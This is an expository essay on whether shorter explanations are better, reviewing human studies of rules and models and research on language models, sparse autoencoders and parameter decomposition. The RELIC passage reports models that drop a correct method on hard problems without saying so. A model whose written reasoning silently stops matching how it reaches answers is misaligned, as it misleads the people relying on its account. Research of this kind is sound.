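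A small comparison of real algorithms shows that other properties can outweigh length. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, Wang (2017) asked 66 students to predict whether customers would default on credit card payments. Each student applied one model from each of five rule-learning algorithms to two customers.

| Algorithm | Average conditions per model | Time needed | Accuracy of students |
|---|---|---|---|
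| MARS | 10 | least | joint highest |
| SBRL | 15 | third | lowest |
| BRS | 17 | second | joint highest |
| Ripper | 23 | more than twice as long as MARS | in between |
| CBA | 35 | more than twice as long as MARS | in between |

In this experiment, time roughly followed the number of conditions, but accuracy didn't. Students were least accurate with SBRL, which had fewer conditions than three of the other algorithms. Wang suggests that this is because SBRL produces an ordered list, which is plausible, since each rule in such a list depends on the ones above it, as in the flight-delay example. However, the experiment didn't test this explanation, because the five algorithms differ in many other ways. A direct test would write the same model both as an ordered list and as an unordered set. Wang's explanation has some support from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who found in 2016 that people were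 faster and more accurate with unordered sets than with ordered lists.

The shortest model in this comparison was also shorter partly because of how Wang, who designed MARS, counted conditions. In a MARS rule, "the state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon" counts as one condition. If each condition allowed only one value, this would take four rules. The grouped version is probably easier to read, but a description in bits would still have to include all four states, which the count of conditions ignores.

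### Fewer features in a numerical model

The explanations so far were rules. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied a weighted sum, in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

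The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments in the test, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. This design suits our question unusually well because the explanations differ in length but explain nearly the same predictions. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model, and the second repeated it with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices.

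People guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those given the short explanation, which showed two weights, guessed best in both experiments. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, those given the long explanation, which showed all eight weights, guessed worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights.

This is the strongest evidence in favour of short explanations, but even here length wasn't the only difference. Working out a prediction means adding up two products with the two-feature formula and eight with the eight-feature one, so the longer formula takes more calculation as well as more reading. We can't tell whether people would still have struggled with eight weights if they had had, for instance, a calculator.

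Better guesses didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people's own price estimates were less accurate than the model's, so they would have done better to follow it. Those who saw the two weights didn't follow it more closely than those given an eight-feature black box. In the third experiment, there was also no meaningful difference in how far people moved their initial estimates towards the model's prediction.

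The last apartment in the test was chosen because the model would misprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This comparison pools the short and long visible models, so it measures the effect of showing the weights, not the effect of how many there were.

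The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they added a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. In the third, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments. The attention a reader gives to an explanation isn't available for checking the case itself. This is a reason to keep explanations short, regardless of how well people understand the model.

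### Which explanation people prefer

In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that affects comprehensibility. The experiments above partly address the first point, but they measure what people can do with an explanation, not whether they accept it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues call this acceptance "plausibility" and tested whether it depends on a rule's length. They used machine-learned rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each of the 158 pairs had a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. Without seeing how accurate the rules were, 258 crowdworkers made 1,002 judgements of which rule in a pair was more plausible.

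The table shows the correlation between length and preference, where a positive number means that people preferred longer rules.

| Subject | Judgements | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of life | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People didn't prefer the shorter rules in any of the four subjects, and in two they preferred the longer ones. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules, so it may depend heavily on those particular rules.

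Some of this preference may be an error. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding a condition to a description can make it sound more fitting even though it can never make it more probable.

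People may also misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with participants who had first passed questions about the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities. For mushrooms, it fell from 0.37 to 0.28 but remained clear, so misreading "and" can't be the whole explanation.

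The statistics that usually accompany a rule may push people further towards long rules. In one of the pairs, the shorter rule predicts bad ratings for English-language films, and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The longer rule adds the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The one-point difference means very little because the second figure comes from so few films. But *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes evidence that people give too much weight to a percentage and too little to the size of the sample behind it. Extra conditions often raise the percentage and shrink the sample, so this bias would favour longer rules.

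There are also good reasons to want a longer rule. "If it has a trunk, it's an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants in a zoo, but it leaves out their size, ears and tusks. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish discriminative rules like this one from characteristic rules, which list what the members of a group have in common. Someone who wants to know what a model's high-risk patients are like needs a characteristic rule, which will usually be longer.

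Prior knowledge also affects how much detail people want. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models more understandable than smaller ones when the subject was labour agreements, which they probably knew something about. They found smaller models more understandable when the subject was contact lenses, which they probably didn't know about. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a method that showed how every attribute counted for or against the diagnosis. Doctors may expect to see a condition considered even if the tree could drop it without losing accuracy.

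A rule's content can easily matter more than its length. People rated "many events take place there" and "it has hosted the Summer Olympics" as good explanations of a city's high quality of life. They gave low ratings to a rule about having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. The higher-rated rules are also shorter, but that is very unlikely to be why they are better.

Psychologists have found a similar conflict in how people judge causes. In 2007 Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain symptoms that could be caused by one disease or by two. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose two. But in 2017 Zemla and colleagues studied everyday explanations from sources such as the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and found that simplicity didn't predict which ones people thought were good.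 People preferred explanations that included more causal mechanisms.

The two findings are compatible because the extra causes played different roles. In Lombrozo's experiments, the single disease already accounted for every symptom, so a second disease added an assumption and explained nothing more. Everyday events often have several causes, and leaving one out leaves part of the event unexplained. Zemla and colleagues think people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. This resembles the two-part code, which favors a longer hypothesis if it accounts for enough of what the shorter one leaves unexplained. But neither study measured explanations in bits, and an explanation can make an outcome seem inevitable without predicting it well.

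### When preference and performance part ways

People who had to use the rules disliked longer ones, unlike people who only judged them. After each question, Lage and colleagues asked participants to rate how hard the explanation was to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. In both domains, participants found explanations harder to use when they had more lines, terms or new concepts, although accuracy hardly changed. Adding one concept affected the rating as much as adding about four or five lines, and the ratio was similar for the time participants took. The ratings were therefore a reasonable guide to effort, but would have been a misleading guide to accuracy.

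Someone who only has to say which rule sounds more reasonable avoids the effort of applying a longer one. The crowdworkers who judged mushroom rules didn't have to sort mushrooms with them. This may be why extra conditions made rules seem more plausible in one kind of study and harder to use in the other, though the two also used different rules and asked different questions. A direct test would have the same people rate a pair of rules before and after using them.

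People's confidence is an even worse guide. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people read a language model's explanation of its answer and judged whether the answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation expressed doubt with a phrase such as "I am not sure".

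Explanations can similarly raise confidence when people use them to predict a model, even if accuracy improves little. In the user study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study didn't compare explanations of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether shorter ones would have inflated confidence less.

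Shortening explanations doesn't automatically solve this problem. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short or absent ones prevented this overreliance but reduced trust. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Kulesza and colleagues on recommendation systems, where complete explanations were important for understanding accurately how the system worked. A shorter explanation can make readers appropriately cautious or leave out what they need to know, and we can only tell which by testing what they can do with it.

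## Does length decide whether learned knowledge can be stated and followed?

Someone may know a rule in the sense that they act in accordance with it, can put it into words (verbalisation), or can apply it after someone else has stated it. In the Island Game, people often found the right move towards a three-move win without being able to describe a good strategy. A rule's description length is the same in all three cases, so if length decided how well people know a rule, those who can follow a short one should usually be able to state it too.

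### Short rules that people can't put into words

Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge, which people can use but not state. But a full description of how to ride one might be very long. To find out whether length is the obstacle, we need a tacit rule with a short description.

In 1984 the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the participant chose a workforce from 1 to 12 (in hundreds of workers), and the computer reported an output from 1 to 12 (in thousands of tons). The goal was to hold output at 9. The computer used the formula

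output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random error of −1, 0 or 1.

If the last output was 7, the best choice is a workforce of 8. Keeping the workforce at 9 doesn't work, because output would swing between 7 and 11, give or take the random error.

Practice made people better at controlling the factory, but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instructions improved their answers, but improved their control only when they also had to think aloud as they worked. So even when the formula was one line long, people could learn to act on it without learning to talk about it, and vice versa.

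Experiments on category learning, many by the psychologists Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox, use an even shorter rule. Participants sort lines that differ in length and angle into two groups, and find out after each answer whether they were right. In one version only length matters, so long lines belong to group A and short ones to group B. In the other version both features matter, and a diagonal separates the groups on a graph of length against angle. People can learn to sort the lines well in this second version, but they typically can't explain how.

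In the code we used for the loans, naming a feature takes 4 bits. If both features run from 1 to 100, naming a number takes about 7 bits. "Group A if length is above 50" names one feature and one number, so it takes about 11 bits. "Group A if length is greater than angle" names two features, so it takes 8 bits. The rule that people struggle to state is the shorter one. A stricter count would also include a factor to convert millimetres and degrees to a common scale, which might bring the second rule to 15 bits, but that is still very short.

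The obstacle seems to be vocabulary. People don't say that a line is longer than it is steep. If the objects were rectangles and the features were height and width, the same formula would mean "taller than it is wide", which is easy to say. Feldman's formula lengths predicted difficulty well for categories built from features such as black and triangular, which people can name and combine in words. Counting the diagonal rule as long because English has no phrase for it would be circular, since we would be using what people can say to set the length that is supposed to predict what they can say.

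### Is the knowledge really non-verbal?

Ashby and Maddox think people have at least two learning systems. One tests rules that people can put into words, and the other gradually links what they see to a response, much as in learning a motor skill. On this view, the second system learns the diagonal categories. Part of the evidence is that when feedback is delayed by a few seconds, people learn the diagonal categories much less well, while their learning of the one-feature categories suffers far less.

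Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish argued in 2011 that such results can be explained without two systems. The diagonal task is also harder than the one-feature task because it depends on two features instead of one, and any disruption may impair performance more on a harder task.

A similar dispute concerns the sugar factory. David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that a test of verbal knowledge has to ask for the information that people actually used. A participant may remember that choosing 8 worked when output was 7 without ever having learned the formula. Questions about how the factory works would miss this knowledge even if the participant could easily report it. In 1995 Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found that performance on the task fitted this kind of memory for particular situations. Earlier, William Stanley and colleagues had asked people to explain the task to a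 partner at intervals during practice. People's control improved well before their explanations became useful, but their later explanations did help others.

So some of this knowledge may be verbal, but that does little to support description length as a measure of explanation quality. If people control the factory by remembering cases, the short formula describes the factory, not what they know. A list of remembered cases takes more bits than the formula, but people may find it easier to learn and to report.

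### Can language models state the rules they follow?

Researchers can test the same abilities in language models, and early results showed gaps in both directions. In 2023 Linlu Qiu and colleagues gave models a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as lists of numbers before and after some operation, and asked for the rule. The models proposed good rules when a separate program tested their proposals on the examples and they could revise the ones that failed. But they often made mistakes when they had to apply the rules, even ones they had proposed.

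Dane Sherburn, Bilal Chughtai and Owain Evans (2024) tested whether models that had learned to classify short texts by a simple rule could also state the rule. GPT-4 was much better at this than GPT-3, which completely failed to state 7 of 10 rules even after training on correct explanations. Every rule had a short, simple statement in English, but only GPT-4 could usually find it.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) measured acting and stating on the same tasks in Hero's Journey, a text-based adventure game. The player has to defeat a guardian whose class (such as ranger) and role (such as prophet) are visible. Records of earlier adventures contain enough information to work out what defeats each kind of guardian, but they are mixed with four records that follow no pattern. In half of the eight tasks, class and role determine the weapon the player needs. In the other half, they determine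 extra steps, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon. Both halves use the same four forms of rule:

- additive, where class and role each contribute a number and the sum matters;
- compositional, where class settles one thing, such as the weapon's size, and role settles another, such as its colour;
- conditional, where class decides which of the two things the role controls;
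- override, where one special role always has the same requirement, whatever the rest of the rule implies.

To measure verbalisation, the researchers asked each model to describe the rule. Another language model scored each answer 0 if it gave the wrong rule, 1 if it partly recognised the rule's structure and 2 if it identified the rule. On a sample of 99 answers, this model's scores matched those of two human raters about as well as the raters' scores matched each other. The scores below are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

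To measure play, they multiplied the success rate by an efficiency score. If there are n options and the player succeeds on try t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

which is 1 for success on the first try and 0 for success on the last. With five options, success on the third try gives about 0.17. (The paper's own worked example gives 0.42, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

The study tested six models, mostly small or medium-sized by 2026 standards. Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the correlation between stating the rule and playing efficiently was 0.54. It was 0.72 for the weapon tasks and 0.36 for the tasks with extra steps, where it was not statistically significant. For people the correlation was 0.85, though only seven took part. These figures don't show that being able to state a rule makes a model play better, because a more capable model may do better at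 both.

The individual results show how far the two can diverge. The "guessing" column gives the score that the efficiency formula assigns to a player who tries every option once in random order.

| Task | Model | Guessing | Play | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, compositional | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Weapon, override | Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Weapon, conditional | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
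| Extra steps, additive | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Extra steps, compositional | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

A guesser would do about as well as the models in the third and fourth rows, so those rows are weak evidence that a model can succeed without stating the rule. Zheng and colleagues also suspected that models sometimes succeeded without the rule. They varied the number of useful records for two models, from none to twice as many as the rule required. On four tasks, play improved until there were enough records to identify the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were working out the rule. On the conditional weapon task, scores peaked with fewer records than that. The researchers attribute this to copying, since a model that has seen only a few weapons is more likely to pick the right one from among them.

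The override result in the second row is harder to explain as guessing. Gemini may have had something like tacit knowledge of the rule, or it may have matched each new guardian to an earlier one with the same class or role, as the sugar factory's managers may have relied on remembered cases. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

The last row shows the opposite gap. GPT-OSS-120B partly recognised the rule in many cases but almost never played well. A model that knows the answer can still fail to go to the right places or do things in the right order. When GPT-5.4-mini only had to name the weapon or the steps, its accuracy was higher than its game score by 0.10 on the weapon tasks and 0.27 on the others. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because only the game penalised extra tries.

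Zheng and colleagues didn't set out to vary the length of the rules, but two of their rules allow a comparison. The compositional weapon rule has six entries, linking three classes to sizes and three roles to colours. The compositional rule for extra steps has four, linking two classes to actions and two roles to positions in the sequence. Models' average score for stating the rule was about 0.40 for the longer rule and 0.09 for the shorter one, the opposite of what we would expect if length determined how easily models state a rule. The shorter rule came with fewer records and concerned the order of events, and either of these could have mattered more than two extra entries.

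### What a longer list of instructions costs

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measures how well a language model applies a list of rules as the list grows. Every rule has the form "lake -> stone", which tells the model to replace each "lake" in a text with "stone". The text is a meaningless sequence of nouns, so understanding it doesn't help the model. Because no replacement affects another, a program can check each one separately.

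These rules are unusually well suited to a study of description length because each one names two words from a vocabulary of 2,220, which takes about 22 bits. Doubling the number of rules therefore doubles the length of the list.

Longer lists of instructions usually come with longer tasks. To separate the effects of the two, Kutomanov built each text from a chosen number of distinct words, repeated a chosen number of times. A text with 64 distinct words, each appearing 10 times, always has 640 words, whether the model has to replace one of the distinct words or all 64. This keeps the length of the text fixed, but more rules still mean that the model has to replace a larger share of the words, which greatly affects its accuracy. With eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right when the text had only eight distinct words, but nearly all of them right when it had 64, even though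 that text was longer.

The analysis therefore estimated separate effects for the number of rules, the share of words to replace and a rule's position in the list. It treated text length and position in the answer together, because the effect of each depends on the other. The data were 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The results are in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so a 90% success rate, with odds of 9 to 1, is about 2.2 logits.

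| Change | Estimated loss in logits |
|---|---|
| Twice as many rules | 0.43 |
| A rule in place 65 to 128 of the list instead of first | 1.05 |
| Twice as much text, for texts above roughly 270 words, early in the answer | 1.60 |
| A word twice as far into the answer, beyond the early part | 2.67 |
| Replacing every word instead of very few | 9.35 |

Doubling the list of rules multiplies the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65, which would reduce a 90% success rate to 85%. With 65 to 128 rules, the log-odds are about 2.8 lower than with a single rule, which would reduce 90% to about 35%. So a longer explanation makes the model less reliable, even when the model has to do the same amount of work on the text. But applying the same rules to a word twice as far into a long answer reduces reliability about six times as much as doubling the list.

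This statistical separation is imperfect because it assumes that the effects add up on the logit scale, and because the estimates for the number of rules are moderately correlated with those for text length, the share of words to replace and position in the list. The figures also describe only one model, and later models can probably handle more rules. In a larger study that Kutomanov cites, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and even the best model included only 68% of them when given all 500. But each extra word also made it harder to write a coherent report, so we can't attribute the decline to the number of instructions alone.

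The word pairs are random, so the list has no shorter description, but many real explanations do. For example, "Replace every animal with its young" might express the same thing as 50 separate rules. Comparing how well a model follows that sentence and the written-out list would test whether compression helps, and the effect could differ from that of having fewer rules.

### When the rules depend on one another

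Unlike replacement rules, the rules of a grammar are not easy to apply one at a time, because the result of one rule determines which others apply. In a context-free grammar, each rule defines what a symbol can turn into. For instance, "S → A B" means that S can become A followed by B, and other rules turn A and B into further symbols or words. The grammar generates a string if some sequence of rules turns the starting symbol S into that string.

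*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a randomly generated grammar and a string, and asked whether the grammar generates the string. The 200 grammars had up to 500 rules such as "S → A B", and the strings had up to 50 symbols. The best of eight models, OpenAI's o3, was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model became less accurate as the grammars grew, and all were at or below chance on the largest.

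Every model also became less accurate with longer strings, usually with a steep drop somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols. The grammar is the explanation, so its length stays the same when the string changes, but its execution cost doesn't. Standard methods for this problem take time proportional to

number of rules × (length of string)³.

Doubling the size of the grammar doubles the work, while doubling the length of the string multiplies it by eight. With the same grammar, a string of 50 symbols takes about 1,000 times as much work as a string of 5.

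The models' written reasoning suggests why they failed. On small problems, they often worked through the rules step by step, but as the strings got longer, they shifted to rough cues such as string length. One model rejected a string because it lacked a symbol that wasn't even in the grammar. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning of three models, and found that the share of answers based on the rules peaked at short strings and then fell quickly. The amount of text the models wrote also peaked early, at about a tenth of what they were allowed, although the correct method requires more steps for longer strings. So a model that can state a correct method and carry it out on an easy case may abandon it on a hard one without indicating the change.

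Grammars of similar size also differed considerably in difficulty, and most of the models had trouble with the same ones, so something besides the number of rules must make a grammar hard to apply. The models date from spring 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the work a long string requires is a property of the problem and hasn't changed.

### A test of whether models favour shorter rules

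Length might still affect which rules a model learns. Training a language model to predict text is equivalent to training it to encode the text in fewer bits, so we might expect the model to favour rules that take fewer bits to store. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a version of this idea by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. If models favour shorter rules, they should prefer the correct solutions more strongly as the rule behind the false ones gets longer.

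The false rule multiplies two numbers and then adds a constant from a table. The constant's position in the table, counting from 0, is the remainder when the first number is divided by the table's size. For example, if the table contains 3, −2, 5 and 1, the false answer to 6 × 7 is 47 instead of 42, because 6 divided by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, and the constant at position 2 is 5. Krestnikov made a series of such rules, with tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants, while keeping the calculation and the size of the errors the same.

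The measure is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the total probability it gives to the correct and false answers. A model that only reproduces how often each kind of answer appeared in training would score 50%. The table gives results for models with 86 million parameters.

| Number of constants in the false rule | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's share against the one false answer in the training text | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
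| Correct answer's share against all false answers the rule could produce | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

Krestnikov shows that the rise in the first row, which resembles the predicted effect, comes from how the preference for correct answers is measured. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half equally among ten false ones. Compared with any single false answer, the correct one has 50% against 5%, or 91% of their combined probability. Yet the ten false answers together are as likely as the correct one. Counting all the false answers removes the rise. Krestnikov therefore withdraws an earlier claim that the preference for correct answers grows with the description length of the false rule.

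This result shows that a longer false rule didn't move the models towards the truth, but length may still have affected learning. Krestnikov explains the first row by suggesting that the models had learned less of the longer tables and so spread their probability over more false answers.

A further experiment suggests that length isn't the best predictor of learning either. The table stayed at ten constants, and only the rule for selecting one of them changed. In one version, the last digit of one number in the problem selected the constant. In others, the model had to add the last digits of two or three numbers and use the last digit of the sum. For models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share, measured against the single false answer in use, was 65% with one digit, 89% with two and 92% with three. The false answer was evidently much harder to predict when the models had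 to add digits first. Yet "add the last digits of these two numbers" is only slightly longer than "take the last digit of this number", and much shorter than a table of 64 constants.

When the model couldn't learn how the rule selected its constant, the correct answer's share against all the possible false answers was about 5 points above 50%, compared with about 7 points below 50% when a single digit selected the constant. Krestnikov concludes that the outcome depends on whether the model can learn to predict the false answers, though the fall below 50% might also reflect less confidence in the correct answer.

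### Teaching without a written rule

If learnability matters and length is a poor guide to it, researchers can test learnability directly. Lisa Schut and colleagues did this in a 2025 study that searched AlphaZero for chess concepts people might not know. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

The researchers represented each concept as a list of numbers giving a direction in the network's internal activity. They looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and favoured lists that were mostly zeros. This is a preference for short descriptions, but they didn't rely on it to decide which concepts were worth teaching. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if this student then chose better moves in new positions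 of the same kind. They also removed concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

Four top grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played there, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. With only four players and no comparison group, we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice or differences between the positions.

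The lesson was a set of positions and moves, not a written rule. The list of numbers that defined a concept would have been useless to the grandmasters, however short it was. They could use the examples because they already knew how to read a position and compare two plans, even though a set of examples may take more bits than a good sentence about what the examples have in common.

The study didn't compare the examples with such a sentence, so it doesn't show that words would have failed. The grandmasters' better play also doesn't mean that they could have stated what they had learned. A follow-up could teach some players with examples, some with a written rule and some with both, then test their moves and their explanations separately. Berry and Broadbent's results suggest that players given only the written rule might improve their explanations more than their moves.

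## Do methods that minimise description length find better explanations of neural networks?

Schut and colleagues kept an AlphaZero concept only if a student could learn from it. Most methods for decomposing neural networks don't test for this. They search through an enormous number of possible explanations for a short one that still reproduces what the network does. A complexity proxy is most likely to fail under that kind of search. The methods also differ in what they shorten.

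| Method | What it describes | What it keeps small |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | the network's activations on each input | the number of active features, or the bits needed to send them |
| Parameter decomposition | the weights that matter on each input | the number of weight parts in use, and the complexity of each part |
| Weight-sparse training | a network trained to have few connections | the number of connections needed for a task |

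### Activations as a message

At each layer, the language model GPT-2 represents a token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that list with a few active features and their strengths. Researchers usually try to keep the number of active features low. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose instead to minimise the number of bits needed to describe the active features and their strengths.

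They imagine someone who has to send the activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, which is the dictionary that turns features back into activations, and then lists the active features for each token. Among SAEs whose error stays within a chosen tolerance, the best is the one with the shortest message. If L0 features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, one token takes at most

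L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. As with the loan conditions, log₂ D is the cost of naming one item on a list.

A published SAE for GPT-2 has a dictionary of 25,000 features, 65 of which are active per token. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the formula gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

At the opposite extreme, the dictionary has an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one such text takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. Adding the formula's other term, 7 bits, gives 2,006 bits. The paper reports 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, so Ayonrinde and colleagues seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest message, but the message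 at this extreme is only 1.4 times as long, rather than ten times. The comparison also favours the SAE, as they acknowledge, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

The formula leaves out the decoder because the sender transmits it only once. This makes little difference for the SAE, whose 25,000 entries take about 134 million bits at the same precision, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But we could also build a dictionary with one entry for each list of activations that occurs in those billion tokens. Naming an entry takes 30 bits, so the formula gives 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. This dictionary is a copy of the data, and we can rule it out only by counting the 5,376 bits needed for each of its billion entries. A short message per token therefore doesn't indicate a good explanation if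 the dictionary can grow with the data.

### Splitting features

SAEs with larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Some splits draw a useful distinction, but researchers have found dozens of features that all represent the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small example to show how counting active features encourages such splitting.

Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of tokens, independently of one another. An SAE could have one feature for each. It could also have three features, for A without B, B without A, and both together. To find the description length, we add up the entropy of each feature, which is the average number of bits needed to report whether it is active:

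H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the feature is active.

| | Two features | Three split features |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each is active | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 |
| Average number active | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Total entropy in bits | 0.938 | 0.954 |

Splitting lowers the number of active features but makes the description longer. If A and B often occur together, splitting makes the description shorter too. For example, if each still occurs in 10% of tokens but they occur together in 5%, the three features take 0.859 bits and the two take 0.938. Minimising description length therefore gives a combination its own feature if the combination is common enough, much as a new word is worth defining if we use it often enough.

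However, the penalty for splitting independent features also depends on how the features are encoded. Both versions distinguish the same four cases: neither property, only A, only B, or both. Encoding the cases directly would take the same 0.938 bits for either version. The split version takes more bits only because the sender reports each of its three features separately, without using the fact that no two are ever active together.

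Ayonrinde and colleagues require each feature to be reported separately so that a reader can interpret it without looking at the others. Under this requirement, which they call independent additivity, the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "the big blue bouncy ball". A dictionary of 25,000 features contains more than 300 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. A more flexible decoder might use such interactions to shorten the message, but a reader could then no longer interpret the features one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues thus concede that compression is not enough. Their requirement resembles local decodability, the virtue that Ayonrinde and Jaburi later proposed.

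The condition allows hierarchies. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE might learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. A hierarchical one would learn "animal" and "bird", and "bird" could be active only when "animal" is. The average number of active features rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so a method that minimises this number would never choose the hierarchy. The description length falls only from 0.573 to 0.569 bits. The hierarchy is closer to how people talk about animals, but a saving of less than 1% is unlikely to explain why.

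Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried their criterion on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes, kept those with the same error, and calculated each one's message length. SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features learned dots and fragments, while those with large dictionaries and few active features learned something close to whole digits from the collection. The shortest message came from an SAE in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

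Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and minimising description length led to them without anyone specifying them. But these SAEs described images, not the inside of a network, and the paper reports no judgements of the features by anyone except its authors. They hope that description length will reduce the need for expensive and subjective ratings. They would first have to show that description length agrees with those ratings, which is the condition Doshi-Velez and Kim set for relying on a formal proxy.

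### Taking the weights apart

Activations are the results of a network's computation, so a good description of them can still leave out how the weights produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore applied MDL to the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes a network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to have three properties:

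- faithfulness, which here means that the components add up to the original weights;
- minimality, which means that few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input;
- simplicity, which means that each component involves as little machinery as possible.

The measure of simplicity is based on rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output.

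Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first passes many features through a layer with fewer dimensions than that, and the method recovered one component per feature. The second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three, up to a small error. Researchers usually can't get evidence this strong that an explanation is faithful, because nobody knows the correct mechanisms of a real language model to compare it with.

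Bushnaq and colleagues applied a later method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), to a language model with 67 million parameters. VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, and a second network learns to estimate how much each part matters for each token. They found about 10,000 parts that matter for at least some tokens, with an average of 205 mattering for any one token.

Naming 205 parts out of 10,000 takes at most about 2,700 bits, but a reader also needs to know what the parts are. Each part contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix it belongs to, so all 10,000 contain between 15 and 38 million. The matrices they describe contain about 28 million. The decomposition therefore doesn't make the whole network much shorter to write down, if at all, but it does shorten the list of things to consider when explaining one token.

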